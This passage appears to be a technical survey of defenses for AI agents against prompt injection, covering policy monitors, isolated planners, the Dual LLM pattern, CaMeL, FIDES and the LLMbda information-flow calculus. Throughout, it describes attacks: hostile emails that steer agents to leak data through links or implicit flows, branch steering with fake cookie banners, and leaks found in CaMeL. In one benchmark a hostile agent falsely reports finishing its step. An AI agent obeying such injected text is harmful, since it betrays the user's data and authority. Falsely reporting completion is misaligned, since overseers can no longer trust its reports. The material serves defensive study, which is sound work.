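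Even a careful policy may allow a harmful call. At the end of Progent's example, the policy lets the agent send the user Slack messages with any text. In one of the emails, an attacker could ask the agent to include a link whose address contains the inbox. If link previews are on, Slack would then deliver the inbox to the attacker, as in the spreadsheet case. Progent's language can express a rule against links, which would close this gap, but no pattern can separate an accurate summary from a false one. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They also dropped two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a particular hotel, because even a person could not recognize them.

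A similar problem arises when the agent accepts the supplier's higher price. A rule requiring Maria's recorded approval for every reply about prices would prevent this, but the monitor would have to identify which replies are about prices, which again means judging text. Requiring her approval for all mail to suppliers avoids that judgment but interrupts her more often.

### How much can better policies fix?

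The most direct way to protect a policy is to finalize it before the agent reads anything untrusted. Progent's first policy depends only on the user's request and the list of tools, so a stranger's email cannot influence it. The policy may still allow too much, as the 2.5 percent attack success rate shows, but an attacker can exploit only the mistakes already in it. A fixed policy also cannot adapt to what the agent reads. If it allows only a search for Alice's email, the agent cannot do anything on her list.

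Developers can also set a few permanent rules that take priority over the ones a model writes. In Progent, a call that a permanent rule forbids stays forbidden whatever the model adds later. But in Progent's algorithm, the model's rules apply wherever no permanent rule does, so if the only permanent rule forbids payments, the model can still allow email. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that the combined policy never allows more than the permanent rules allow by themselves. The guarantee that forbidden calls stay forbidden is still enough for Maria's address list, if her developer writes the list as a ban on every address outside it.

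Blocking everything that the policy doesn't mention also helps. Progent does this by default, so a forgotten rule usually makes a task fail, and the user notices. Invariant's rules instead list forbidden sequences, so a forgotten rule may let an attack succeed unnoticed.

Mistakes in a policy are easier to repair than mistakes in a classifier. Koomullil's log of successful attacks showed which clauses were missing, and a new clause covers every wording that leads to the same action. Schneider noted that standard verification tools can analyze policies of his type, and that developers can test the policies on sample scenarios before relying on them. Such a test could have exposed the reversed rule about personal information.

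Even under the best policy, the model chooses among the allowed calls after reading the stranger's email and fills in every field the rules leave open.

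## How does keeping untrusted text away from the planner give a guarantee?

Designers can keep the stranger's email from influencing an agent's choice of tool calls by having the model make that choice before it reads any mail. Suppose Maria asks for a summary of her new mail. A model that has seen only her request and the list of tools writes a three-step plan: fetch the new messages, summarize them, and show her the result. Conventional software then carries out the plan. None of the steps sends mail, so the stranger's instruction to forward the salary messages has no effect on what leaves the mailbox, however susceptible the model is to such instructions.

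### The argument and its premises

*PlanGuard* (2026) describes the planner, the component that chooses the tool calls, as a function:

> plan = P(I, T)

Here I is the user's instruction and T is the set of tool definitions. Incoming email is not an input to P, so two runs that differ only in the email produce the same plan. The email also doesn't affect the random choices a language model makes as it writes. This is noninterference applied to the choice of actions. A plan for summarizing an email can be made without reading the email, but a useful answer has to draw on it, so Gupta's masked network could not provide noninterference for the model's answer.

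The argument works for any planner, including one that would obey every instruction it read. It needs three premises:

- the planner's input contains no untrusted text;
- nothing derived from untrusted text goes back to the planner;
- the software makes only the calls in the plan, and a model that reads untrusted text cannot make calls itself.

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner lets programmers prove a property of conventional software instead of proving that a network with billions of parameters withstands every possible email. They have to prove that the code that assembles the planner's input never copies an email into it, which they can check by reading the code. The plan then works like a parameterized SQL query, with the email as the value.

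Small conveniences can break these premises. If Maria pastes a paragraph of the stranger's email into her request, it reaches the planner as trusted text. If the software shows the planner the whole conversation, an earlier summary of that email reaches it too. Tool descriptions can also carry hostile text if Maria installs tools that other people wrote. *SPA* (2026) reduces this risk by having the planner work from generic tool descriptions, which a separate stage later matches to the installed tools.

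*PlanGuard* itself relaxes the third premise. Another model reads the untrusted text and proposes tool calls, which the software compares with the plan. The software blocks any call to a tool that the plan doesn't mention. But if only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the plan. The guarantee therefore covers which tools the agent uses, but not how it uses them.

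### Judging the source instead of the meaning

A filter has to classify an email by its meaning, and the same words can be routine from Jonas and an attack from a stranger. Separation depends only on where a text came from, which software can record when the text arrives. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the most principled defenses as those that rely on provenance instead of inspecting content. Cleverer wording doesn't help an attacker because such defenses don't check wording. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, contrasted this approach with detectors, for which he considered a 99 percent success rate "a failing grade".

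*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the problem to one that processor designers faced. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, and attackers used to insert code as data and then run it. Processors can now mark a region of memory as data and block code there from running. No defense inside a language model is as dependable, so the paper recommends labeling text by source and checking tool calls outside the model.

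*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof of a stronger claim, that no model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if it represents instructions and data the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. Its reasons are that such a model cannot reliably recover where text came from, that attention lets untrusted text influence the computation that decides what to do, and that finite training cannot guarantee equal treatment of infinitely many phrasings. The proof does not rule out a very low failure rate.

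A proof is also possible without separation. Maria's address list allows one, since the mail server's check holds even if the model reads everything and treats it all as true. With both the address list and the isolated planner, trusted software decides based on a fact it can look up, such as an address or a source, so nobody has to prove anything about what an email means.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

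Operating system designers met a version of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler could write there, it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

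Every part of the system had done what its programmers intended. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Adding rules about which files a program could open didn't help much, because each new permission made some safe program unsafe and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

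His solution used *capabilities*. A capability is a permission attached to a program or a piece of data that specifies what may be done with it. In Hardy's version, it identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write there. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

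Maria's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. A single model uses her authority over the mailbox while it processes a stranger's text.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A *privileged model* receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted content but has no tools, and designers should expect it to obey an attacker at any moment. A controller, which is conventional software, sits between them.

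Suppose Maria asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then writes "Your latest email, summarized: `$VAR2`", and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the message. The privileged model has planned the whole task using only the variable names.

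Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model must pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Attackers can also still trick the user. A hostile email could put an instruction in Maria's summary to copy a block of scrambled text containing her private data into a form on some website, in exchange for a funny picture.

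### Six patterns

Two years later, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six designs that share one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. David C recommends a similar rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

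| Pattern | How it works | What it blocks | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Instructions hidden in anything a tool returns. | A wrong choice from the list, if the request itself contains hostile text. |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. | Calls that are not in the plan. | Changes to what the planned calls contain, such as the body of an email. |
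| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another step combines the answers. | Interference by one document with the handling of the others. | A wrong answer about the hostile document itself. |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model plans using variable names, and the quarantined model processes the text. | Hostile text reaching the model that has tools. | False or malicious values inside the variables. |
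| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data. | The same, with every step fixed in advance. | False or malicious values in the program's variables. |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. | Instructions in the prompt that would affect the final answer. | Instructions that affect the query. |

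The last pattern is for cases where the user is the attacker. For example, someone asking a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to give a huge discount. If the chatbot writes its answer from the database results alone, its input at that step no longer includes the instruction.

The protection a fixed plan gives depends on the tools in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file-organizing assistant that has committed to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Hostile text in a file can still cause the assistant to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

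Map-reduce is stricter. Suppose an agent has to collect this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is mistaken for an invoice, which its author could have achieved without any injection by writing a fake one. The pattern therefore limits an attacker to supplying false data, but it doesn't protect against that data.

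### How CaMeL runs a request

Willison's 2023 design had a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out in 2025. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes, and an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

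*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. *Control flow integrity* means that only the planner determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data flow security* means that untrusted text cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs. Splitting the assistant into two models provides only control flow integrity.

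The DeepMind and ETH team's own system, CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", adds checks on the data. Suppose Lena works for Maria and asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss at maria@firm.example. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, much like this one, which is adapted from an example by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues:

```
events = read_calendar("today")
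schedule = quarantined_llm("List these events by time", events)
send_email(recipient="maria@firm.example", body=schedule)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line and attaches tags called *capabilities* to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tags record the value's *sources* (where it came from) and its *readers* (who may see it). A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

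Now suppose that an outsider has sent Lena a calendar invitation with hostile text in its description.

| Step | What happens | What the hostile text can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The privileged model writes the program | It sees Lena's request and the list of tools. | Nothing |
| The interpreter reads the calendar | It tags the events. A description by Lena counts as trusted and one by somebody else as untrusted. The readers are Lena and the people invited. | The contents of `events` |
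| The quarantined model formats the events | It returns text, which the interpreter stores in `schedule` with the inherited tags. | Every word of `schedule` |
| The interpreter reaches `send_email` | The policy checks the recipient. The address came from Lena's request, so the call goes ahead. | The body of the email, but not its recipient |

If the invitation contains an instruction to send the schedule to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write text. The recipient is in the third line of the program, which was complete before the interpreter opened the calendar. In Bob's case, the address would carry a tag showing that it came from the notes. The policy could then block the email or ask the user to approve it.

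The invitation can still change the schedule, for example to say that the afternoon's meetings are off and that Maria should approve a certain invoice by five o'clock. Maria would then read this in an email from Lena's account, even though every check had passed. A policy could refuse to send text from untrusted sources, but then Lena could not send any schedule that included an outsider's event. A rule that the recipient must be among the readers would protect confidentiality, but Lena would be asked for approval whenever Maria wasn't invited to one of the events. Neither rule would check whether the schedule was accurate.

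A CaMeL policy can also be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) examines the rule for sending money, which requires that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to see the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the payee's details come from the email. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a hostile web page can inflate the payment because the rule doesn't restrict the amount.

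### Checking the plan before it runs

A plan in the form of a program has another advantage, because ordinary verification tools can analyze it before the agent does anything. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, translates each plan into a finite diagram of the states it can pass through. A *model checker*, a program that examines every path through such a diagram, then tests it against rules such as

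> AG (a direct message is sent ⇒ its recipient is trusted)

where AG means "at every point on every path". In one example, a plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address there, and sends him a message. The checker rejects this plan and returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses it to write a new plan. No tool has run yet, so this feedback contains no untrusted text.

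The diagram lets every loop run any number of times, so the checker may reject some safe plans, but it won't miss a violation because of a loop. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo this way. The other six depend on facts nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a shared file when the agent opens it.

CaMeLoT can also check rules that span the whole task, including some that a runtime monitor cannot enforce, such as "every incident ticket gets resolved or passed on." Like the rule that every complaint gets an answer, this isn't a safety property, but a model checker can detect whether a plan has a path on which the ticket stays open.

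None of this guarantees that a plan is good. In a test without attacks that used a small model as the planner, 22 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT because the plan didn't do what the user had asked. CaMeL's designers also left a formal treatment of their system to later work. *The LLMbda Calculus* says that data tracking in such systems is easy to get wrong at its boundaries.

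### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses rely on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific applications instead. They consider an email assistant a good candidate because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on the content of incoming emails.

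Other tasks require that dependence. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent fetching last week's sales figures from a billing service. The service replies that the address in the plan is out of date and that a new one has replaced it. No attack has taken place, but an agent that can't revise its plan will fail however often it tries. Debugging is worse, because a programmer who reads one error and changes the code can't know what the next error will be. AgentDojo hardly measures this problem. By a count that Xiang and colleagues cite, only 6 of its 97 tasks require a new plan or policy, so its results may make isolated planners look more capable than they are.

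One response is to write the alternatives into the plan, as Foerster and colleagues did for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so the plan needs branches for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan never ran.

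But a model looking at the screen has to choose which branch of the plan to follow. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. If the plan says to close any cookie banner, the model can mistake the ad for one and click it, which opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Control flow integrity still holds, because the agent never leaves its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists as an open question how a planner that cannot see the screen can recover from a state it didn't anticipate. Another isolated design, for web browsing, decides on one page element at a time without the text of the others. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) acknowledges that this design's planner cannot compare values across elements, which it would need to do to find the cheapest flight.

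### Letting a little information through

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, instead relax the isolation by letting the quarantined model send the planner numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but nothing else. In place of a customer's review, the planner in their shopping agent receives a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product and another number for how relevant it is. No injection succeeded in their case studies.

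This is a weaker property than noninterference, since the review still affects what the planner does. But a score from 0 to 10 has only 11 possible values, so it can change the planner's behavior in at most 11 ways, and a developer could test them all. Jacob and colleagues keep lists of numbers short because a long list could encode a message. A single whole number with no upper limit could too, so the limit matters more than the type. Short text is also risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a programming agent could safely read the names of outside functions if each had at most 30 characters. In his commentary on their paper, Willison offered a name that fits, `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which alludes to a command that deletes files.

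*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to replanning. Its planner coordinates a team of agents, any of which may be hostile. An agent that cannot finish its step may not explain why in its own words. It must choose from a fixed list of 13 conditions, such as "information not found" or "access denied", and the planner receives only those choices. Even if several conditions apply at once, there are fewer than 8,200 possible reports for each failure. The planner then repairs the plan using seven permitted operations, such as adding a step or reassigning one to another agent, and software checks the result against the user's policy.

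An agent of this kind could recover from the outdated billing address by reporting that its instructions were wrong, so that the planner could add a step to look up the current address. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, *Kaer* blocked 92.3 percent of attacks in tests by Mallick and colleagues, compared with 35 percent for a system with no defense. In most of the successful attacks, a hostile agent claimed to have finished its step instead of reporting a failure. It returned a harmful result that later steps used but the planner never saw.

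Xiang and colleagues doubt that fixed rules can handle every revision to a plan. Conventional software can check that a revised plan uses only permitted tools, but it can't easily determine whether an unfamiliar address is the billing service's real replacement or a source the attacker controls. They would have a language model decide, given only a structured description of the proposed change and never the raw text. They accept that this gives up a full formal guarantee and aim instead to make attacks harder to carry out.

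Alice's to-do list is harder still, because the text that the planner needs is a set of instructions. If the user names in advance the actions that Alice may request, such as posting a summary or booking a room, the quarantined model can report which of them she chose. The planner never reads her email, so no wording in it can add an action to the list. But anyone who can alter the email can still request the actions already on the list. The email from Maria's supplier poses a similar problem. A planner that never reads it cannot be persuaded by his claim that she approved the price, though it would also miss a true approval. If the plan instead has the quarantined model report whether the email shows that Maria approved, a single false "yes" is enough to send the acceptance.

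## What has been proved about information flow through agents?

CaMeL's tags protect Maria only if they are correct when the interpreter checks them. If a tag disappears while a program copies or combines values, the policy may allow a call it was written to block. *Information-flow control*, the general method behind such tags, labels data by source and secrecy, carries the labels through every computation, and checks them before data leaves. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s and have ways to prove that labels don't get lost.

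### Four labels and how they combine

The simplest useful scheme marks each piece of data with U if an attacker could have written or altered it, and with S if it is secret.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| { } | trusted and public | the opening hours, as Maria wrote them |
| {U} | untrusted and public | the stranger's email |
| {S} | trusted and secret | Maria's salary table |
| {U, S} | untrusted and secret | a supplier's confidential offer |

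When a program combines two values, the result's label gets every letter that either value's label had. This operation is the *join*, written ⊔. A summary of the stranger's email and the salary table gets {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S}. Data may flow only to a place whose label includes all of the data's letters. Labels with an order and a join of this kind form a *lattice*.

Real systems often use lists of names instead of letters as labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each document with its permitted readers and possible authors. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text based on both. The text's list of possible authors includes everyone on either document's list, because any of them could have influenced it.

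Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input affected a given word of its output. The usual solution is to give the output the join of all the input labels, so one hostile email makes everything the model writes afterward untrusted.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a tool call with serious consequences, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read the data. If Maria's assistant obeyed the stranger and tried to forward the salary messages, the call would violate both policies.

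### Leaks that copy nothing

A program that pastes a salary into an email creates an *explicit flow*, because it copies the secret. An *implicit flow* reveals a secret through the program's choices, as in the stranger's trick with the opening hours:

```
if salary > 50000:
    reply("We open at nine")
else:
    reply("We open at ten")
```

Both replies are fixed, public sentences, so a system that labels only copied data would let them through. To catch the leak, the system also needs a label for the program's current position, called the *program counter label* or *pc*. Inside either branch, pc is {S}, because a secret determined which branch ran. Anything the program sends from there gets at least the label {S}, so the policy blocks both replies.

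### Why the definition compares two runs

Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, because the log of a single run can't show whether a reply leaked anything. If the assistant replied "We open at nine", for example, whether that reply leaked anything depends on what the assistant would have replied if the salary had been lower.

Let *n* be the highest label an observer can see. Write x ~ₙ y if two inputs look the same to that observer, meaning that they may differ only in data whose label is not within *n*. A program P satisfies noninterference at level *n* if

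> for all inputs x and y: if x ~ₙ y, then P(x) ~ₙ P(y)

For secrecy, the observer sees public data, and x and y may differ in Maria's salary table. The program above fails because two such inputs can produce different replies. For protection against hostile text, the observer sees only trusted data, and x and y may differ in the stranger's email. The formula requires every trusted result, such as the recipient of a payment, to be the same whatever the stranger wrote.

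A runtime monitor can't compare runs, so it uses labels to check a stricter condition during a single run. The proof must show that any program that obeys the label rules also satisfies the original property, which is defined over pairs of runs.

### FIDES: a guarantee for one agent loop

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES around an ordinary agent loop, in which each tool result goes back into the conversation. FIDES labels every message, argument and result. When parts of a result would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores them in variables and gives the model only the variables' names. The model can still read the trusted parts.

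If the model needs the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model about it or open the variable. Opening the variable makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential calls from then on.

The formal guarantee covers this loop with any set of tools, and it treats the language model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input. The property is *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Let *g* be the sequence of changes that one run makes to the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

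> if data stores d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too

Since *g* is the same on both sides, the definition doesn't count what an observer learns from the agent's choice of *g*. The leak through opening hours satisfies the definition, because the action "send 'We open at nine'" has the same effect whatever the salary is. Costa and colleagues accepted this weakness because ruling out these implicit flows would have meant forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their model also leaves out leaks through timing and network packet size.

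In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data can easily affect control flow, as it can in an agent. For example, an agent with a separate branch for each possible digit could send a five-digit salary in five messages, each a fixed sentence.

The definition published in May 2025 is also weaker than the software. It treats the conversation as part of the program's control, so if the model reads a salary and types it into an email, the number is already a constant in *g*. The definition therefore allows this direct leak, but FIDES would block the email because the number comes from a conversation with a secret label.

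FIDES has a second deliberate relaxation. Its labels can record that a value is limited to yes or no, or to a short list of choices, and a policy may accept such a value even if it comes from untrusted text. For example, an agent can create a calendar event after a quarantined model classifies an email as a meeting request. Garby and colleagues point out that an auditor reviewing a run later can't tell whether an accepted value was an intended exception or a leak. Costa and colleagues didn't use this option in their tests.

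No AgentDojo attack got past FIDES with the policies on, except in three cases that the benchmark counted as successes but Costa and colleagues judged harmless. However, they had labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer who doesn't know the attacks in advance can't choose labels this way.

In one task, the user asks the agent to change the account password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious without reading its untrusted description, and the policy allowed the password change because the amount was labeled trusted. In practice, whoever makes a payment also chooses the amount, so an attacker could control it too.

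Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats the output of any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label incoming email would therefore get no protection from it and no warning.

### A language for agents

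Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every agent that a programmer or a model might write. They designed a small programming language called LLMbda, which they first presented in February 2026 in *The LLMbda Calculus*. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with a conversation that programs can change:

- `send` adds a prompt to the conversation;
- `recv` gets the model's response and runs it as code;
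- `fork` runs part of a program on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy;
- `clear` empties the conversation.

The shorthand `@` sends a prompt and receives the response. A quarantined model is then just a short function, shown here in simplified form:

```
quarantine = \prompt. fork (let _ = clear in @prompt)
```

The function copies the conversation, empties the copy, queries the model there and returns only the answer. The hostile text never enters the main conversation. In CaMeL and FIDES, this isolation is a fixed part of the architecture, but an LLMbda programmer can use it wherever it helps.

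Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation. The conversation's label covers everything the program has sent to the model, and each response inherits it. If the response is a program, it runs with pc set to that label.

If the stranger's email gets the model to write a program that pays him, LLMbda runs the program but labels everything the program computes as untrusted. The payment function begins with an `assert`, a command that stops the run unless a value's label is within a stated limit. The untrusted label fails this check, so no money moves. The proof makes no assumption about what code hostile text can cause the model to write.

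### Noninterference when answers are random

The definition above assumes that a program always gives the same result for the same input. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so Garby and colleagues compare probabilities instead. They also allow for runs that never finish, including runs that a label check stops. Whether a run finishes may depend on a secret and so leak information about it. Their guarantee is *termination-insensitive*, meaning that it allows this leak, as most work on information flow does.

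Garby and colleagues found that comparing only the runs that finish gives the wrong definition. For example, a program might pick "Hi" or "Hello" at random, then get stuck if it picked "Hello" and the salary is high.

| Salary | "Hi" | "Hello" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The salary affects only whether the program finishes, so a termination-insensitive definition should accept the program. But among finished runs, the probability of "Hi" is either 0.5 or 1, depending on the salary.

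Under the definition that Garby and colleagues adopted, two distributions are *compatible* if both could come from the same distribution with some runs cut short. Formally, μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a distribution ω that is at least as large as both for every outcome and adds up to at most 1. In the example, the two rows are compatible because ω can give 0.5 to each greeting.

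Now suppose the program always finishes and picks "Hi" with a probability of 0.6 for a low salary and 0.4 for a high one, and otherwise picks "Hello". Then ω must assign at least 0.6 to each greeting, for a total of 1.2, which is more than 1. The distributions are incompatible, as they should be, because the greeting now reveals something about the salary.

The full property is *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*:

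> if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

Here C is the conversation so far, e is the program with its data, and m is the highest label the observer can see. The double brackets stand for the probabilities of all the results this observer can tell apart. In words, if two starting points differ only in data the observer can't see, the visible results have compatible probabilities.

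Garby and colleagues proved this for every LLMbda program without endorsement and for every observer. If both programs always finish, the probability distributions of what the observer sees are identical. Otherwise, the distance between the two distributions is at most the average of the two programs' probabilities of not finishing. In the greeting example, that limit is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

The proof constructs ω using a second, hypothetical way of running programs, which skips any computation whose label goes beyond what the observer can see and returns an empty placeholder instead. Because this version can't get stuck in hidden code, each visible result is at least as likely as in the real run. It also never uses hidden data, so both starting points give the same distribution, which is the ω that the definition requires.

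### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its label tracking. Suppose a program tries to tell an outsider whether an account balance is above some threshold. If it sends an email directly from inside the test, CaMeL blocks the email because the branch depends on a secret. But the program can use two extra variables instead:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
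if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program actually assigns to it.

| Step | Balance above threshold | Balance not above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Test the balance | `tmp` becomes False and secret | `tmp` stays True and public |
| Test `tmp` | Skipped. `rich` stays True and public. | `rich` becomes False and stays public |
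| Test `rich` | The email goes out | No email |

In both runs, `rich` holds the answer to the secret question but has a public label. When the balance is above the threshold, the leak depends on an assignment that never happens, so CaMeL cannot label it. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

The standard remedy is to stop a program that tries to change public data while pc is secret. In LLMbda, a program can overwrite only the conversation, so the rule means that a program in a secret branch can't add a message to a public conversation. Stopping the run may reveal one bit, such as whether the balance is above the threshold, but the theorem allows this leak.

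A leak of one bit per run can reveal a whole secret if someone can repeat it. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after an error and doesn't track labels. If a program attempts a forbidden call only when the first binary digit of a salary is 1, whether an error occurs reveals that digit, and later attempts can reveal the others. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planner, but nobody has proved that this closes the leak.

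An LLMbda agent runs its retry loop inside the language, so the labels cover the loop too. The leak could still return if an outside script restarted the whole agent each time it stopped.

A stranger would find it hard to exploit either leak by email, because the malicious instruction would first have to reach CaMeL's isolated planner. But Garby and colleagues also found a flaw that a benign plan could trigger. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a text template, CaMeL treats the resulting text as trusted.

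### The verified program calls the model

Researchers often prove a theorem about a mathematical description and then write separate software that is supposed to match it. Any difference between the two can void the guarantee. Garby and colleagues wrote their interpreter in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so their theorems are about the same function that runs the agent and queries the language model. They believe their interpreter is the first software for running agents with machine-checked security theorems about the program itself.

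The proof does not cover the language model itself. In Lean, it is represented by an "oracle", a table fixed in advance that contains one reply for each request and each possible conversation. In a real run, the interpreter gets the reply over the internet instead. Another theorem shows that if the replies in the table are drawn at random with the model's own probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities used in the noninterference theorem.

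The guarantee still depends on some unverified parts. The code that contacts the model must work, developers must label data sources correctly, and every sensitive tool must check labels. LLMbda also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, but Maria's mail server is a separate system.

### Marking untrusted data as trusted

Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted text. Suppose Maria's assistant sorts incoming mail into a few categories and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The category comes from the email, so it is labeled {U}, and a mail function that requires a trusted subject would reject it. *Endorsement* is an explicit step that marks untrusted data as trusted. LLMbda's command for this is `endorse`, which an auditor can search for in a program.

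If the program accepts only eight categories, endorsing the result gives the sender just three bits of influence over the subject line.

Endorsement deliberately gives up part of the guarantee, since untrusted text can now affect trusted results. Garby and colleagues proved that it doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. When a program endorses a value, the new label is

> pc ⊔ (the trust level the programmer chose, the value's original secrecy)

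Endorsing a secret password therefore leaves it secret. Under their second theorem, *insulated* noninterference, the property above still holds for any observer who can see data of every trust level. It holds whatever the attacker writes and however often the program endorses data, so even a careless endorsement can't let hostile text leak secrets, except through unfinished runs.

Including pc in the formula also prevents code written under a stranger's influence from endorsing its own results. Such code runs with pc set to {U}, so anything it endorses stays untrusted. The protection fails if the program endorses the stranger's text before turning it into code, because that code then runs as trusted.

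To prevent this, Garby and colleagues suggest adding a third letter, E, to anything a program has endorsed and refusing to endorse it again. They also describe a version of the command that accepts only values from a fixed list. It has to endorse the value before comparing it with the list, because otherwise the branch would depend on untrusted data and the endorsement would have no effect. They haven't yet proved how much extra protection either change gives.

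### The banking test

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Like CaMeL, it has a model write a program before reading any untrusted data. But if the program failed on real data, the error could make the conversation untrusted and spoil the next attempt. Randori therefore tries programs on made-up data until one works. It then writes a final version, which may contain endorsements, for the real account.

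The test paired 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three language models. Randori resisted all but two of the 1,296 attacked runs. But for 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call that no sensible program for the task would contain. For example, a program that summarizes recent transactions has no reason to send money. Fixing the program in advance defeats such attacks even without labels, so the labels could make a difference only in the other 47 pairs, or 423 runs. The attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones and didn't target LLMbda.

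The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Garby and colleagues didn't run every combination.

| System | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Qwen3.7-plus (Alibaba) | MiMo-v2.5 (Xiaomi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not run | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | not run | 70.8% |
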